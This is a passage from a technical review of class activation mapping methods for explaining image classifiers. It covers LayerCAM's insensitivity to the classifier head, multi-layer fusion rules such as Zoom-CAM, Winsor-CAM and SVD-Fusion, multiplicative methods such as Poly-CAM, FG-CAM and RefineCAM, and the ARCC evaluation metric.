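PCG-CAM and SVD-Grad-CAM extract the main patterns from the gradients and then reduce them to one weight per channel. Eigen-CAM uses only the activations, which don't depend on the head, so it must score 1.000 in the first column. LayerCAM uses gradients, but its maps changed almost as little as Eigen-CAM's.

The comparison with HiResCAM shows that the inner ReLU is the reason. The two methods were run on the same images, network and layer, and differ only in that ReLU, but HiResCAM's correlation fell to 0.265. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients when it computes its weights, and it has the next-highest correlation among the gradient methods. Both results fit the arithmetic above.

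The first column supports the conclusion that LayerCAM's maps hardly depend on the head. This is narrower than Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' conclusion that image structure, rather than what the model learned, largely determines the maps. When randomization also reached the convolutional layers, LayerCAM's correlation fell to about 0.55, so its maps do depend on learned features. Its correlation was still well above the other gradient methods' 0.26 to 0.36, although the random draws varied a lot at these stages.

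The result also changes how to interpret LayerCAM's localization scores. The next table compares three methods at the deepest convolutional layer, on EfficientNet-B1 for the brain scans and EfficientNet-B0 for the photographs. The deletion and insertion scores come from 180 images in each dataset.

| | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISC, pointing game | 19.9% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
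| BRISC, median lift | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.67 |
| BRISC, deletion (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| BRISC, insertion | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| PASCAL VOC, pointing game | 89.0% | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| PASCAL VOC, median lift | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| PASCAL VOC, deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| PASCAL VOC, insertion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Of the three methods, LayerCAM most often places its highest point inside a tumour, but it scores worst on deletion and insertion in both datasets. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore treat its pointing-game score as weak evidence of a good explanation. A contrast agent makes many tumours stand out in these scans, so the layer's total activity might peak inside the tumour whichever class the user asks about, though the researchers did not test this.

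### Does the problem extend to shallow layers?

The randomization test covers one dataset and one network, and it applies LayerCAM at the deepest layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose that layer to compare all methods under the same conditions, and they acknowledge that LayerCAM was designed to use shallower ones. The result is a good reason not to use LayerCAM at the deepest layer, where it offers little anyway, but it doesn't show how maps from shallower layers behave.

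The arithmetic suggests that part of the problem remains. In a network with a single classifying layer (the head) after the pooling, the gradient at any earlier layer is a weighted sum of the head's weights. If the head is random, the gradient at each position is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its positive part therefore never averages out to zero, and some pattern survives at every layer. The strength of that pattern depends on the network and can only be measured by a test.

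Half of the two-layer SVD-Fusion map comes from a 30 × 30 grid, yet its correlation still fell to 0.280 when the head was random. This suggests that using a finer layer does not necessarily make a map insensitive to the head. The result may not apply to LayerCAM, however, because unlike LayerCAM, SVD-Fusion keeps negative gradients.

Users can easily apply LayerCAM to the deepest layer without meaning to. The usage example in torchcam applies it to `layer4` of a ResNet-18, the last stage, where LayerCAM adds no detail. The library also accepts a list of layers. For a 224-pixel image, passing `layer2`, `layer3` and `layer4` gives maps on 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 grids.

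A paper that says it uses LayerCAM may not give the LayerCAM formula either. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), a paper on diagnosing diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, correctly describes LayerCAM as giving each position its own weight. It then adds "a more general representation" that combines the output of the final convolutional layer with a weight for each channel and a score for each channel's contribution. This is a different method, because each channel's weight is the same at every position. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a heatmap can check whether the code applies a ReLU to the gradient at each position.

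Users can run the head test on their own target layer by randomizing only the classifying layer and checking how much the LayerCAM and HiResCAM maps change. If the HiResCAM map changes and the LayerCAM map barely does, the LayerCAM map mostly shows where the network finds features of any kind and should not serve as evidence for a particular class.

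## Averaging, adding and taking the maximum across layers

*Fusion* combines maps from several layers into one, so that the deep layers provide class information and the shallow layers provide the outline. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the maps, but several experiments suggest that it depends even more on what the shallow maps contain.

### Choosing, rescaling and enlarging the maps

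Most fusion methods compute a map at each layer the user chooses, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge them all to a common size and combine them pixel by pixel. One forward and one backward pass supply the activations and gradients of every layer, so extra layers add little computing time. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that a two-layer map took only 3% longer than ordinary Grad-CAM.

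Rescaling matters because raw values differ in size between layers. If a deep map peaks at 8 and a shallow one at 0.5, their sum looks almost exactly like the deep map. Rescaling gives both the same peak, but a layer with almost no evidence for the class then has as much influence as the others.

Depth is a poor guide to choosing which layers to combine, because neighbouring layers often have the same grid size. For example, the last three convolutions of VGG-16 share a grid, so combining them adds no resolution. *Combi-CAM* sums the Grad-CAM maps from the last convolution of all 32 blocks of EfficientNet-B4. Those blocks have only five grid sizes, and 22 of them have one of the two coarsest. In a plain sum, the weight of each grid size therefore depends on how many blocks the architecture has at that size.

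Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead use at most one layer per grid size, the deepest available, and judge whether a finer grid is needed by the number of cells in the target.

### Three pixels under three rules

The table shows three pixels from a pair of rescaled maps. One lies on the object's edge, one inside the object, and one on a background edge, such as a door frame.

| Pixel | Deep map | Shallow map | Average | Maximum | Product |
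|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object edge | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Object interior | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Background edge | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

Averaging makes the object's edge brightest but leaves the door frame slightly brighter than the object's interior. A threshold at half the maximum keeps all three pixels. Adding the maps gives the same picture, because the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor.

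Taking the maximum keeps the highest value that any layer gives each location. This preserves the object's interior at 0.8, but the door frame becomes as bright as the object's edge. With more layers, the background is more likely to be highlighted.

Multiplying the two layers' heatmaps keeps only the regions highlighted in both. This removes the door frame but also most of the interior, leaving an outline. The next section covers methods that multiply heatmaps.

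Unequal weights can improve the average. If the deep map gets two-thirds of the weight, the three pixels become 0.83, 0.57 and 0.33, and a threshold at half the maximum removes only the door frame. In this example, the interior has a higher value than the door frame once the deep map's weight exceeds about 0.52.

*Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines maps from different methods rather than different layers. It takes the maximum where two maps agree and a soft average where they disagree. On the three pixels, a similar rule across layers would brighten the object's edge but still leave the interior and the door frame nearly equal, because the maps disagree at both.

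A better shallow map helps under any of these rules. If the shallow value at the door frame were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the average there would be only 0.125. On PASCAL VOC, Dong and colleagues found that adding the shallower stages of VGG-16 gave a lower mean IoU than the last stage alone with Grad-CAM, as described earlier. With LayerCAM, the same plain sum raised mean IoU from 26.1% for the last stage to 30.8% for all five.

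### FullGrad: adding up every layer's bias terms

FullGrad adds maps from every layer, but it builds them from the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from the fact that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals its input multiplied by the gradient and summed. With biases $b$, the output for input $x$ is

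$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b$$

For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1) gives 5 when x is 3. The gradient with respect to the input is 2, so the input contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the bias contributes −1. An explanation based only on the input would miss the −1. In a deep network, bias terms like this arise at every layer. Batch normalization also produces them, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the explicit biases.

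A convolutional channel uses the same bias at every position, so multiplying the bias by the gradient at each position gives a map. FullGrad takes the absolute value of each map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it and adds it to the rest:

$$S(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\big(f^b(x)_{l,c}\big)$$

Here $f^b(x)_{l,c}$ is the bias map for channel $c$ of layer $l$, and $\psi$ stands for the three processing steps.

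The original terms add up exactly to the class score, but the processed terms do not. Srinivas and Fleuret call the heatmap approximate. Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class as bright as evidence for it. If the code rescales each channel separately, as in the formula, the size of the bias also cancels out, and the heatmap shows only the pattern of gradient strengths.

Rescaling prevents any one channel from dominating, but layers with more channels still contribute more terms. In VGG-16, nearly three-quarters of the convolutional channels are in the two deepest stages.

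Srinivas and Fleuret report that FullGrad beat other methods in two tests, one that removes pixels and one that also retrains the network afterwards. In their VGG-16 example, no intermediate layer's map marked the object well, but the sum did.

Later comparisons are mixed. Dong and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 28.2% for FullGrad on PASCAL VOC, above Grad-CAM but below five-stage LayerCAM. On their photographs of surface defects, FullGrad scored 22.1%, below Grad-CAM's 25.7%. *Winsor-CAM* reports that, for DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC, FullGrad's maps overlapped the objects more than Grad-CAM's (IoU 0.433 against 0.390), but their pixel rankings predicted the network's response less well (insertion 0.588 against 0.623, deletion 0.251 against 0.242).

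### Zoom-CAM: the maximum over thirteen layers

Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom-CAM*, combine layers by taking the maximum at each pixel. They first weight each position by its own gradient, set negative totals to zero, rescale each layer's map and enlarge the coarser maps with bilinear interpolation. They rejected the average because it smoothed the result across layers, and they wanted crisp maps for training segmentation networks.

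Using all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, Zoom-CAM had a top-1 localization error of 59.11% on ImageNet, compared with 61.95% for Grad-CAM, and a top-5 error of 48.64%, compared with 52.35%. Some of the gain may come from the choice of threshold, which was 25% of the maximum for Zoom-CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM, although a higher threshold makes sense for a rule that brightens the background.

Zoom-CAM's gains in segmentation were smaller. On PASCAL VOC validation images, masks made from ResNet-50 maps had a mean IoU of 38.8% with Zoom-CAM, 38.2% with Score-CAM and 37.1% with Grad-CAM. A segmentation network trained on Zoom-CAM masks reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for masks from the original class activation mapping.

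Zoom-CAM differs from Grad-CAM in both its weights and its layers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the maximum. Shi and colleagues varied the layers separately on ImageNet. The last layer was the best single layer, and adding earlier layers consistently reduced the error, with the clearest gain from combining the last two. Those two layers share a 14 × 14 grid, so that gain cannot come from finer resolution. Shi and colleagues left tests of faithfulness to the model for later work.

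Taking the maximum also causes a problem for the pointing game. Rescaling gives every layer a peak of 1. Enlarging a coarse map usually lowers its peak slightly, because the centre of the brightest cell falls between pixels, but the first layers of VGG-16 already have a 224 × 224 grid and keep their full peak. The highest point of the combined map can therefore be the brightest pixel of the shallowest layer, which has the least to do with the class.

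### Winsor-CAM: limiting the weight of outlying layers

*Winsor-CAM* makes a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer, using one weight per channel. It scores each layer by the average of its channel weights (or the largest, in a variant) and drops layers whose score is zero or negative. To stop a few layers from dominating, it clips the scores at a percentile $p$ chosen by the user, a step called Winsorization. It then converts the clipped scores to weights between 0.1 and 1 and adds up the weighted maps.

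Suppose five layers have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. Without clipping ($p = 100$), the last layer gets a weight of 1 and the others get between 0.10 and 0.17, so the last layer has about 65% of the total weight. With $p = 50$, the limit is the median score of 3. The last three layers then each get 0.15, and the last layer's share falls to 22%. With $p = 0$, all five get 0.1, which amounts to a plain average. Clipping affects only these weights. The published formulas do not rescale the maps, so a layer with large raw values can still dominate.

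The table gives the IoU on correctly classified PASCAL VOC photographs, with bilinear enlargement. The last column uses the best of eleven values of $p$ for each image.

| Network | Last layer | Average of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best $p$ per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| VGG-16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 |
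| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 |

The plain average is worse than the last layer alone in five of the six networks, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' result for VGG-16. Winsor-CAM beats the last layer in five, but the last column overstates what a user can expect. For each image, the evaluators tried eleven values of $p$ and picked one by comparing the maps with the true outline, which a real user would not have. The paper describes this as an upper bound that simulates an expert adjusting the setting. The comparison also favors Winsor-CAM because the other methods were not given eleven attempts per image.

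With one value of $p$ for all images, Winsor-CAM scored between 0.441 and 0.445 on DenseNet-121, still better than the last layer, the plain average and FullGrad. Clipping had almost no effect, as the score was 0.443 without it. Dropping the layers with zero or negative scores and weighting the rest equally gave 0.442, so most of the improvement over the plain average's 0.428 seems to come from dropping those layers.

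The paper reports results for fixed values of $p$ only on DenseNet-121, where plain averaging also worked. On the other four networks where Winsor-CAM beat the last layer, it led by 0.022 to 0.036. Choosing $p$ per image improved the score on DenseNet-121 by at least 0.023 over a fixed $p$, so much of the lead on those four networks could disappear if $p$ were fixed.

The DenseNet-121 results also show that averaging can help without adding resolution. The next table gives the IoU of plain averages over increasing portions of the network, on PASCAL VOC and on PolypGen, a set of endoscopy images with outlined polyps. A dense block is a series of layers with the same grid size.

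| Layers averaged | PASCAL VOC | PolypGen |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution only | 0.390 | 0.313 |
| Last dense block | 0.425 | 0.341 |
| Last two dense blocks | 0.419 | 0.293 |
| Last three dense blocks | 0.424 | 0.273 |
| All layers | 0.428 | 0.265 |

On PASCAL VOC, nearly all the gain comes from the last dense block, whose layers all work on the same coarse grid. This is probably because each layer in a DenseNet adds only a few channels to those already computed. In the standard DenseNet-121, the last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,024 channels that reach the classifier. A map from that convolution misses most of the evidence, and averaging over the block recovers some of it. On the polyps, adding the finer layers then made the average steadily worse.

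### SVD-Fusion: weights from a few gradient patterns

SVD-Fusion, the method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, changes the weights before it combines layers. At each chosen layer, a singular value decomposition splits $G$, the matrix of gradients with positions as rows and channels as columns, into patterns:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern over positions, each $v_i$ says how strongly each channel follows that pattern, and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's overall strength. The method keeps the $k$ strongest patterns:

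$$\hat{G}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

For example, suppose the gradients at three positions are 6, 2 and 0 in one channel and 3, 1 and 0 in another. Scaling the single pattern 3, 1, 0 by 2 and by 1 reproduces both sets exactly. Grad-CAM would replace the gradients in each channel with their average, 2.67 in the first and 1.33 in the second, at all three positions.

Each column of $\hat{G}_k$, put back on the grid, becomes a weight map $M_j$ for channel $j$. The layer's heatmap is

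$$L_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_j M_j \odot A_j\right)$$

where $A_j$ is the channel's activation. If the method kept every pattern, this would be HiResCAM.

No other matrix built from $k$ patterns is closer to $G$ in squared error. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use this to prove that, among such weightings, theirs has the smallest bound on the error in predicting how small changes in the activations affect the class score. But HiResCAM has no such error and still located tumours less well at the deepest layer of the brain scan network, with a median lift of 2.02 against 2.19, so the proof doesn't explain the better localization. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say that a small $k$ makes the map more concentrated but somewhat less accurate.

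To combine layers, the method rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it and takes a weighted sum over a set $\mathcal{S}$ with one layer per grid size:

$$L = \mathcal{N}\left(\sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}} \lambda_l\, \mathrm{UP}\big(L_k(l)\big)\right), \qquad \sum_l \lambda_l = 1$$

$\mathrm{UP}$ is bilinear enlargement and $\mathcal{N}$ rescales the result. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues searched for the best layers, weights $\lambda_l$, and $k$ on training images, and fixed them before testing. For the BRISC brain scans, they selected the 30 × 30 and 8 × 8 grids with equal weights and $k = 3$. For PASCAL VOC, they selected the 28 × 28 and 7 × 7 grids with $k = 1$ and gave the coarse map two-thirds of the weight. Neither selection includes the grid size in between.

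### The same fusion rule with two kinds of weights

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues then tested whether fusion helps regardless of how a method weights the channels. They applied the same fusion rule to their own method and to SVD-Grad-CAM, which also decomposes the gradients but then reduces each channel to one weight.

| Weights | Layers | BRISC lift | BRISC pointing game | BRISC IoU | VOC lift | VOC pointing game | VOC IoU |
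|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | Deepest | 1.63 | 20.5% | 11.7% | 1.54 | 90.0% | 37.5% |
| One per channel | Two | 1.47 | 18.7% | 10.0% | 1.46 | 90.5% | 35.1% |
| One per position | Deepest | 2.19 | 25.8% | 14.9% | 1.72 | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| One per position | Two | 2.31 | 43.3% | 15.4% | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% |

Fusion made every score on the brain scans worse when it used one weight per channel, but raised the pointing game score by 17.5 points when it used a weight for each position. Together with Dong and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, this is good evidence that adding a finer layer helps mainly when its map is already fairly clean.

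The test doesn't isolate the effect of the final averaging, because SVD-Grad-CAM also decomposes each channel separately while SVD-Fusion decomposes them together. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose the pair of layers and the fusion weights to suit SVD-Fusion, and a different pair might have suited SVD-Grad-CAM better. They didn't fuse HiResCAM maps, which would have shown whether the gain depends on keeping only a few patterns or whether any position-by-position weighting would help as much.

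On the brain scans, fusion greatly improved the position of the highest point but barely changed the lift. This follows partly from the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose the two enlarged maps have total values $m_1$ and $m_2$ and energy shares $s_1$ and $s_2$. Before the final rescaling, the fused map's energy share is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 m_1 s_1 + \lambda_2 m_2 s_2}{\lambda_1 m_1 + \lambda_2 m_2}$$

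The weighted sum's energy share always lies between $s_1$ and $s_2$, so it can't exceed that of the better map. This limit doesn't apply to the location of the highest point. The deep map may contribute a broad blob that covers the tumour and some of its surroundings, and a bright cell in the fine map can then move the peak inside the tumour. When fusion improves on the deep map's energy share, the fine map must have had a higher share than the deep one. The fine map might then have scored better on its own, but the researchers report no results for it.

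### Small objects gain and large ones lose

Fusion raised the pointing game score on PASCAL VOC by 21.4 points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. The table shows how fusion changed all three localization scores, in percentage points, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues narrowed the set to smaller objects.

| Photographs | Number | Pointing game | IoU | Energy share |
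|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,401 | +3.6 | −2.9 | −0.49 |
| Object under 10% of the image | 186 | +14.5 | +1.5 | +0.45 |
| Object under 5% of the image | 103 | +21.4 | +3.3 | +0.55 |

IoU and energy share switched from losses to gains at the size noted earlier, between 4.5 and 3.3 cells, though energy share changed little in either direction. The 21.4 points equal a net gain of 22 photographs.

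IoU probably falls for large objects because the finer layer adds sharp local peaks. These raise the map's maximum, so the cut-off at half the maximum excludes more of the object's interior. IoU can therefore drop even when the map stays on the object.

The trend on PASCAL VOC predicts a gain of 17.4 points for targets the size of the average brain tumour, and the measured gain was 17.5. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues warn that this match may be partly luck, because the two experiments used different networks, fusion weights and numbers of patterns.

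The results for individual tumour types fit the size rule less well. Fusion raised the pointing game score from 7.3% to 27.7% for pituitary tumours, from 14.6% to 23.6% for gliomas and from 53.4% to 75.1% for meningiomas. Pituitary tumours are by far the smallest and had the largest relative gain, but meningiomas, the largest, had a slightly larger gain in percentage points.

### A worse deletion score and no multi-layer rivals

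On the brain scans, fusion worsened the deletion score from 0.453 for the deepest layer to 0.510, which is also worse than the scores for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The insertion score hardly changed, going from 0.845 to 0.847. On PASCAL VOC, fusion slightly improved both scores.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that deletion guided by a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. They add that deletion is least reliable on medical scans, where the altered images look nothing like the training data. Both points are reasonable, but they give weight to their good insertion score even though insertion also relies on altered scans. The finer layer may also have highlighted pixels that the classifier did not need, and the published scores can't rule this out. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend the single-layer version when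 deletion is the metric that matters.

The main comparison also gives fusion an advantage, because the eight rival methods used only the deepest layer. In the pointing game on the brain scans, SVD-Fusion scored 43.3% and HiResCAM 25.4%. With one layer, SVD-Fusion scored 25.8%, so nearly all of its lead comes from the second layer. The tests did not include FullGrad, Zoom-CAM, Winsor-CAM or LayerCAM maps merged across layers. *Winsor-CAM* does include FullGrad, but it too tests LayerCAM only at the last layer. The published scores therefore don't show whether SVD-Fusion would beat a plain sum of LayerCAM maps from the same two grids.

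## Multiplying deep maps into shallow ones

In the product of two layers' heatmaps, the deep map determines roughly where the class is, and the shallow map adds detail within that region. A plain product also dims the inside of an object, as the three-pixel example showed. Poly-CAM and FG-CAM each include a step that counteracts this dimming, while RefineCAM uses the plain product.

### Poly-CAM sharpens the map one layer at a time

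Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, start with an ordinary class activation map $\mathrm{CAM}_L$ at the last convolutional layer $L$. They enlarge it to the next finer grid, multiply it by a normalized map from the layer with that grid, and repeat until they reach the finest grid:

$$P_L = \mathrm{CAM}_L, \qquad P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(\mathrm{CAM}_l) \odot \mathrm{UP}(P_{l+1})$$

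$\mathrm{UP}$ enlarges a map by bilinear interpolation. $\mathrm{LNorm}$ divides each value by the average of its block, the group of fine cells (usually 2 × 2) under one coarser cell.

Suppose a deep cell inside an object has the value 0.8 and the four finer cells under it are all 0.1. Normalization divides each finer value by their average, giving 1, so the product stays at 0.8, where a plain product would give 0.08. If the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, as on the object's edge, the results are 1.44, 1.44, 0.16 and 0.16. The edge now stands out, but the average is still 0.8. On a door frame where the deep value is 0.05, the same four values give at most 0.09. The real method enlarges the block averages smoothly, so it preserves the deep map's values only approximately.

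The normalization can make faint noise in a shallow layer look like strong detail where the deep map is bright. For example, a block with values of 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 and 0 comes out with the same contrast as one with 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Without normalization, the maps in Englebert and colleagues' examples shrank to a few high-contrast features such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes highlighted objects outside the class.

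Poly-CAM uses one weight per channel and no gradients. One version uses Score-CAM's weight, which is the class probability when only the channel's region is visible. Another hides that region and uses the drop in probability as the weight. A third, PCAM±, adds the two weights. If the probability is 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.5 with only the channel's region visible and 0.3 with that region hidden, the three weights are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1. Hiding a region tends to bring out context in the map. In one photograph, the version that hides regions attributed part of a mountain to the class "barn".

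These weights are slow to compute. The five VGG-16 layers that Englebert and colleagues use have 1,472 channels in total, so PCAM± takes nearly 3,000 runs of the network per heatmap. In the journal version, *Poly-cam*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2024) add a variant that switches off groups of similar channels inside the network. They report that this reduces the computation to that of an ordinary Score-CAM.

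### How much each finer layer adds

Englebert and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet images, using the insertion score minus the deletion score (higher is better). The table compares PCAM± with maps that use the same kind of weights but only one layer. In the "product" columns, each row shows the result of multiplying the maps from that layer and all deeper ones.

| Layer | VGG-16, product | VGG-16, layer alone | ResNet-50, product | ResNet-50, layer alone |
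|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second deepest | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Third deepest | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fourth deepest | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Shallowest | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The products still work at fine resolutions where single layers fail badly, so the deep map keeps the shallow ones on the right region. The gain over the deepest layer is modest. In VGG-16 it is 0.04, of which 0.03 comes from moving from a 14 × 14 to a 28 × 28 grid. Continuing to 224 × 224 adds the other 0.01.

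In ResNet-50, the second-deepest layer alone scores 0.39, the same as the full product of five layers. Multiplying that layer into the deepest one gives only 0.33, probably because the normalization makes each block keep roughly the value it had in the deep map. If the finer layer locates the evidence better than the deep one, that correction is lost in the product. Moving the target layer back one stage with these weights would therefore match the full product's score, but on a 14 × 14 grid instead of 112 × 112.

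The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Poly-CAM as competitive on insertion and deletion, which fits the scores. On VGG-16, PCAM± ties with Zoom-CAM at 0.46, ahead of multi-layer LayerCAM at 0.44 and Grad-CAM at 0.40. On ResNet-50, it ties at 0.39 with RISE, which tests thousands of random masks, while Grad-CAM and LayerCAM score 0.35.

Poly-CAM takes one layer from each grid size, but as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, it has no rule for choosing which grid sizes to use for a given target. The VGG-16 scores suggest that it is better to stop after one step unless the target is very small.

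### FG-CAM passes the deep map down through the network's weights

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) presents FG-CAM, which starts at the last layer with the weights from Grad-CAM or Score-CAM rather than computing a separate class map at the shallow layer. It multiplies each channel by its weight but does not yet sum the channels, so every position in every channel has its own importance.

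FG-CAM then moves this importance back through the network one layer at a time, using Relevance-CAM's rule, which divides it among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. At the target layer, it adds up the channels and sets negative totals to zero. FG-CAM can also continue to the pixels, using a variant of the rule that allows for negative pixel values.

The rule generally keeps total importance constant from layer to layer, so the interior of an object does not fade just because shallow channels respond weakly there. It also lets importance shift to a different spatial position. FG-CAM traces importance back through the filters to the locations of the contributing activations, whereas Poly-CAM places the detail directly under each deep cell.

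The table shows insertion minus deletion for VGG-16 with batch normalization, averaged over 2,000 ImageNet images. FG-CAM uses Grad-CAM weights here.

| Grid of the target layer | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 0.285 | 0.466 | 0.506 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.109 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| 56 × 56 | 0.064 | 0.429 | 0.494 |

At the pixel level, FG-CAM scores 0.521 and plain layer-wise relevance propagation scores 0.454. Qiu and colleagues conclude that resolution hardly affects FG-CAM's performance, and the scores support this. But every other method in the table had to work at a shallow layer, while FG-CAM started from the last one. The comparison omits last-layer Grad-CAM enlarged by interpolation, the map most people would otherwise use. FG-CAM's scores may be steady simply because they reflect the quality of its starting map.

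Another metric in the same paper allows a rough estimate of the missing number. With half the pixels removed, the class probability fell by an average of 83.8% for Grad-CAM on the 56 × 56 grid and 19.7% for FG-CAM. In Lee and colleagues' similar test, described earlier, it fell by 23.2% for Grad-CAM at the last stage of VGG-16. The two tests used different versions of the network and removed pixels differently, so the 3.5-point difference between FG-CAM and last-stage Grad-CAM means little. Most of FG-CAM's lead seems to come from using Grad-CAM on the 56 × 56 grid as the baseline.

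Qiu and colleagues also offer a denoised version, which subtracts each channel's average from the importance and keeps only the strongest 10% of the patterns in a singular value decomposition before passing the importance down. On the 56 × 56 grid, this raised the energy share from 0.51 to 0.65 on images whose object fills no more than half the frame. Part of the increase may come from subtracting the average rather than from removing noise. The subtraction pushes weak regions below zero and the final step then removes them, which raises the energy share even if the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The insertion and deletion results, which depend only on the ranking, barely changed.

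### Does FG-CAM's detail depend on the class?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that, with the rule FG-CAM uses to pass importance down, the result depends less on the deep units' importance with each layer. Suppose one deep unit sends 60% of its importance to input A and 40% to input B, and another does the reverse. If the next layer down mixes in the same way, the first unit's shares become 52% and 48%, and after a third layer they are 50.4% and 49.6%, so the result is nearly the same whichever deep unit was important.

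This happens because every share is zero or positive, so the shares cannot cancel each other. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such layers always ends in one fixed pattern. They also proved that the top layers can change only the pattern's overall strength or sign. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost identical. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) found the same thing in a network that answers questions about pictures, where the map for a wrong answer was the same as the map for the right one. The maps still highlighted the object the question was about, so a localization test would have missed the problem.

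FG-CAM should do better than this, because it applies the rule only below the last convolutional layer and takes the class information from Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. Qiu and colleagues' examples show it separating a cat from a dog. The closest case that Sixt and colleagues tested is a mixed method that uses a rule of this family for the convolutions of VGG-16 and a different rule for the fully connected layers. Randomizing the upper layers changed the brightness of each region in its maps but not the structure inside it. In ResNet-50, the mixed method did not keep the regions separate, because the last few convolutions on the 7 × 7 grid already connect distant cells.

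If FG-CAM behaves the same way, the class determines which region is highlighted, but the fine detail within that region would be the same for any class. A photograph of two animals in different places would not reveal this. A better test would compare the heatmaps for two classes with evidence in the same place, such as two breeds on one dog, to see whether the fine detail differs. Qiu and colleagues report no such test, and they evaluate only VGG-16, where the problem should be milder than in a ResNet.

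### RefineCAM multiplies every chosen layer

RefineCAM comes from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* and works with any class activation method. The user chooses a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$ and a target layer $l$. RefineCAM makes a map at the target layer and at every deeper layer in the set, enlarges them to image size with bilinear interpolation, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L_l^{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \in \mathcal{L},\; l' \ge l} L_{l'}$$

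It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The paper compares the product to a logical AND, since a pixel must be important at every layer to stay bright.

Each extra layer makes the rule stricter. With four layers, a pixel at 0.9 in every map ends at 0.66, and one at 0.5 in every map ends at 0.06, so a ratio of less than 2 grows to more than 10. A pixel at 0.9 in three maps and 0 in the fourth ends at 0, so one bad map can erase evidence present in all the others. The paper acknowledges that RefineCAM cannot recover a region that the original maps omit. RefineCAM also dims the interiors of objects, because it has no counterpart to Poly-CAM's normalization.

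### The ARCC score and the synthetic shapes

The paper evaluates RefineCAM with its own metric, ARCC, which combines three scores:

- *ROAD* removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The score is the average difference in class probability between the two orders. The procedure fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels, with some noise, to avoid artificial edges.
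- *Coherency* multiplies the photograph by the heatmap, makes a new heatmap from the result, and correlates the new heatmap with the old one.
- *Complexity* measures how much of the image the map highlights, so a lower value is better.

ARCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity turned around so that higher is better:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

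A low value pulls a harmonic mean down more than it does an ordinary average. For example, a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.2 (which enters as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8) and a ROAD of 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.53 and an ordinary average of 0.67.

ARCC modifies ADCC, a score from *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), by replacing the average drop in class probability with ROAD. A map that is 0.5 almost everywhere gets a good ADCC score because the network still recognizes a photograph at half brightness. But such a map barely ranks the pixels, so it scores poorly on ROAD and ARCC.

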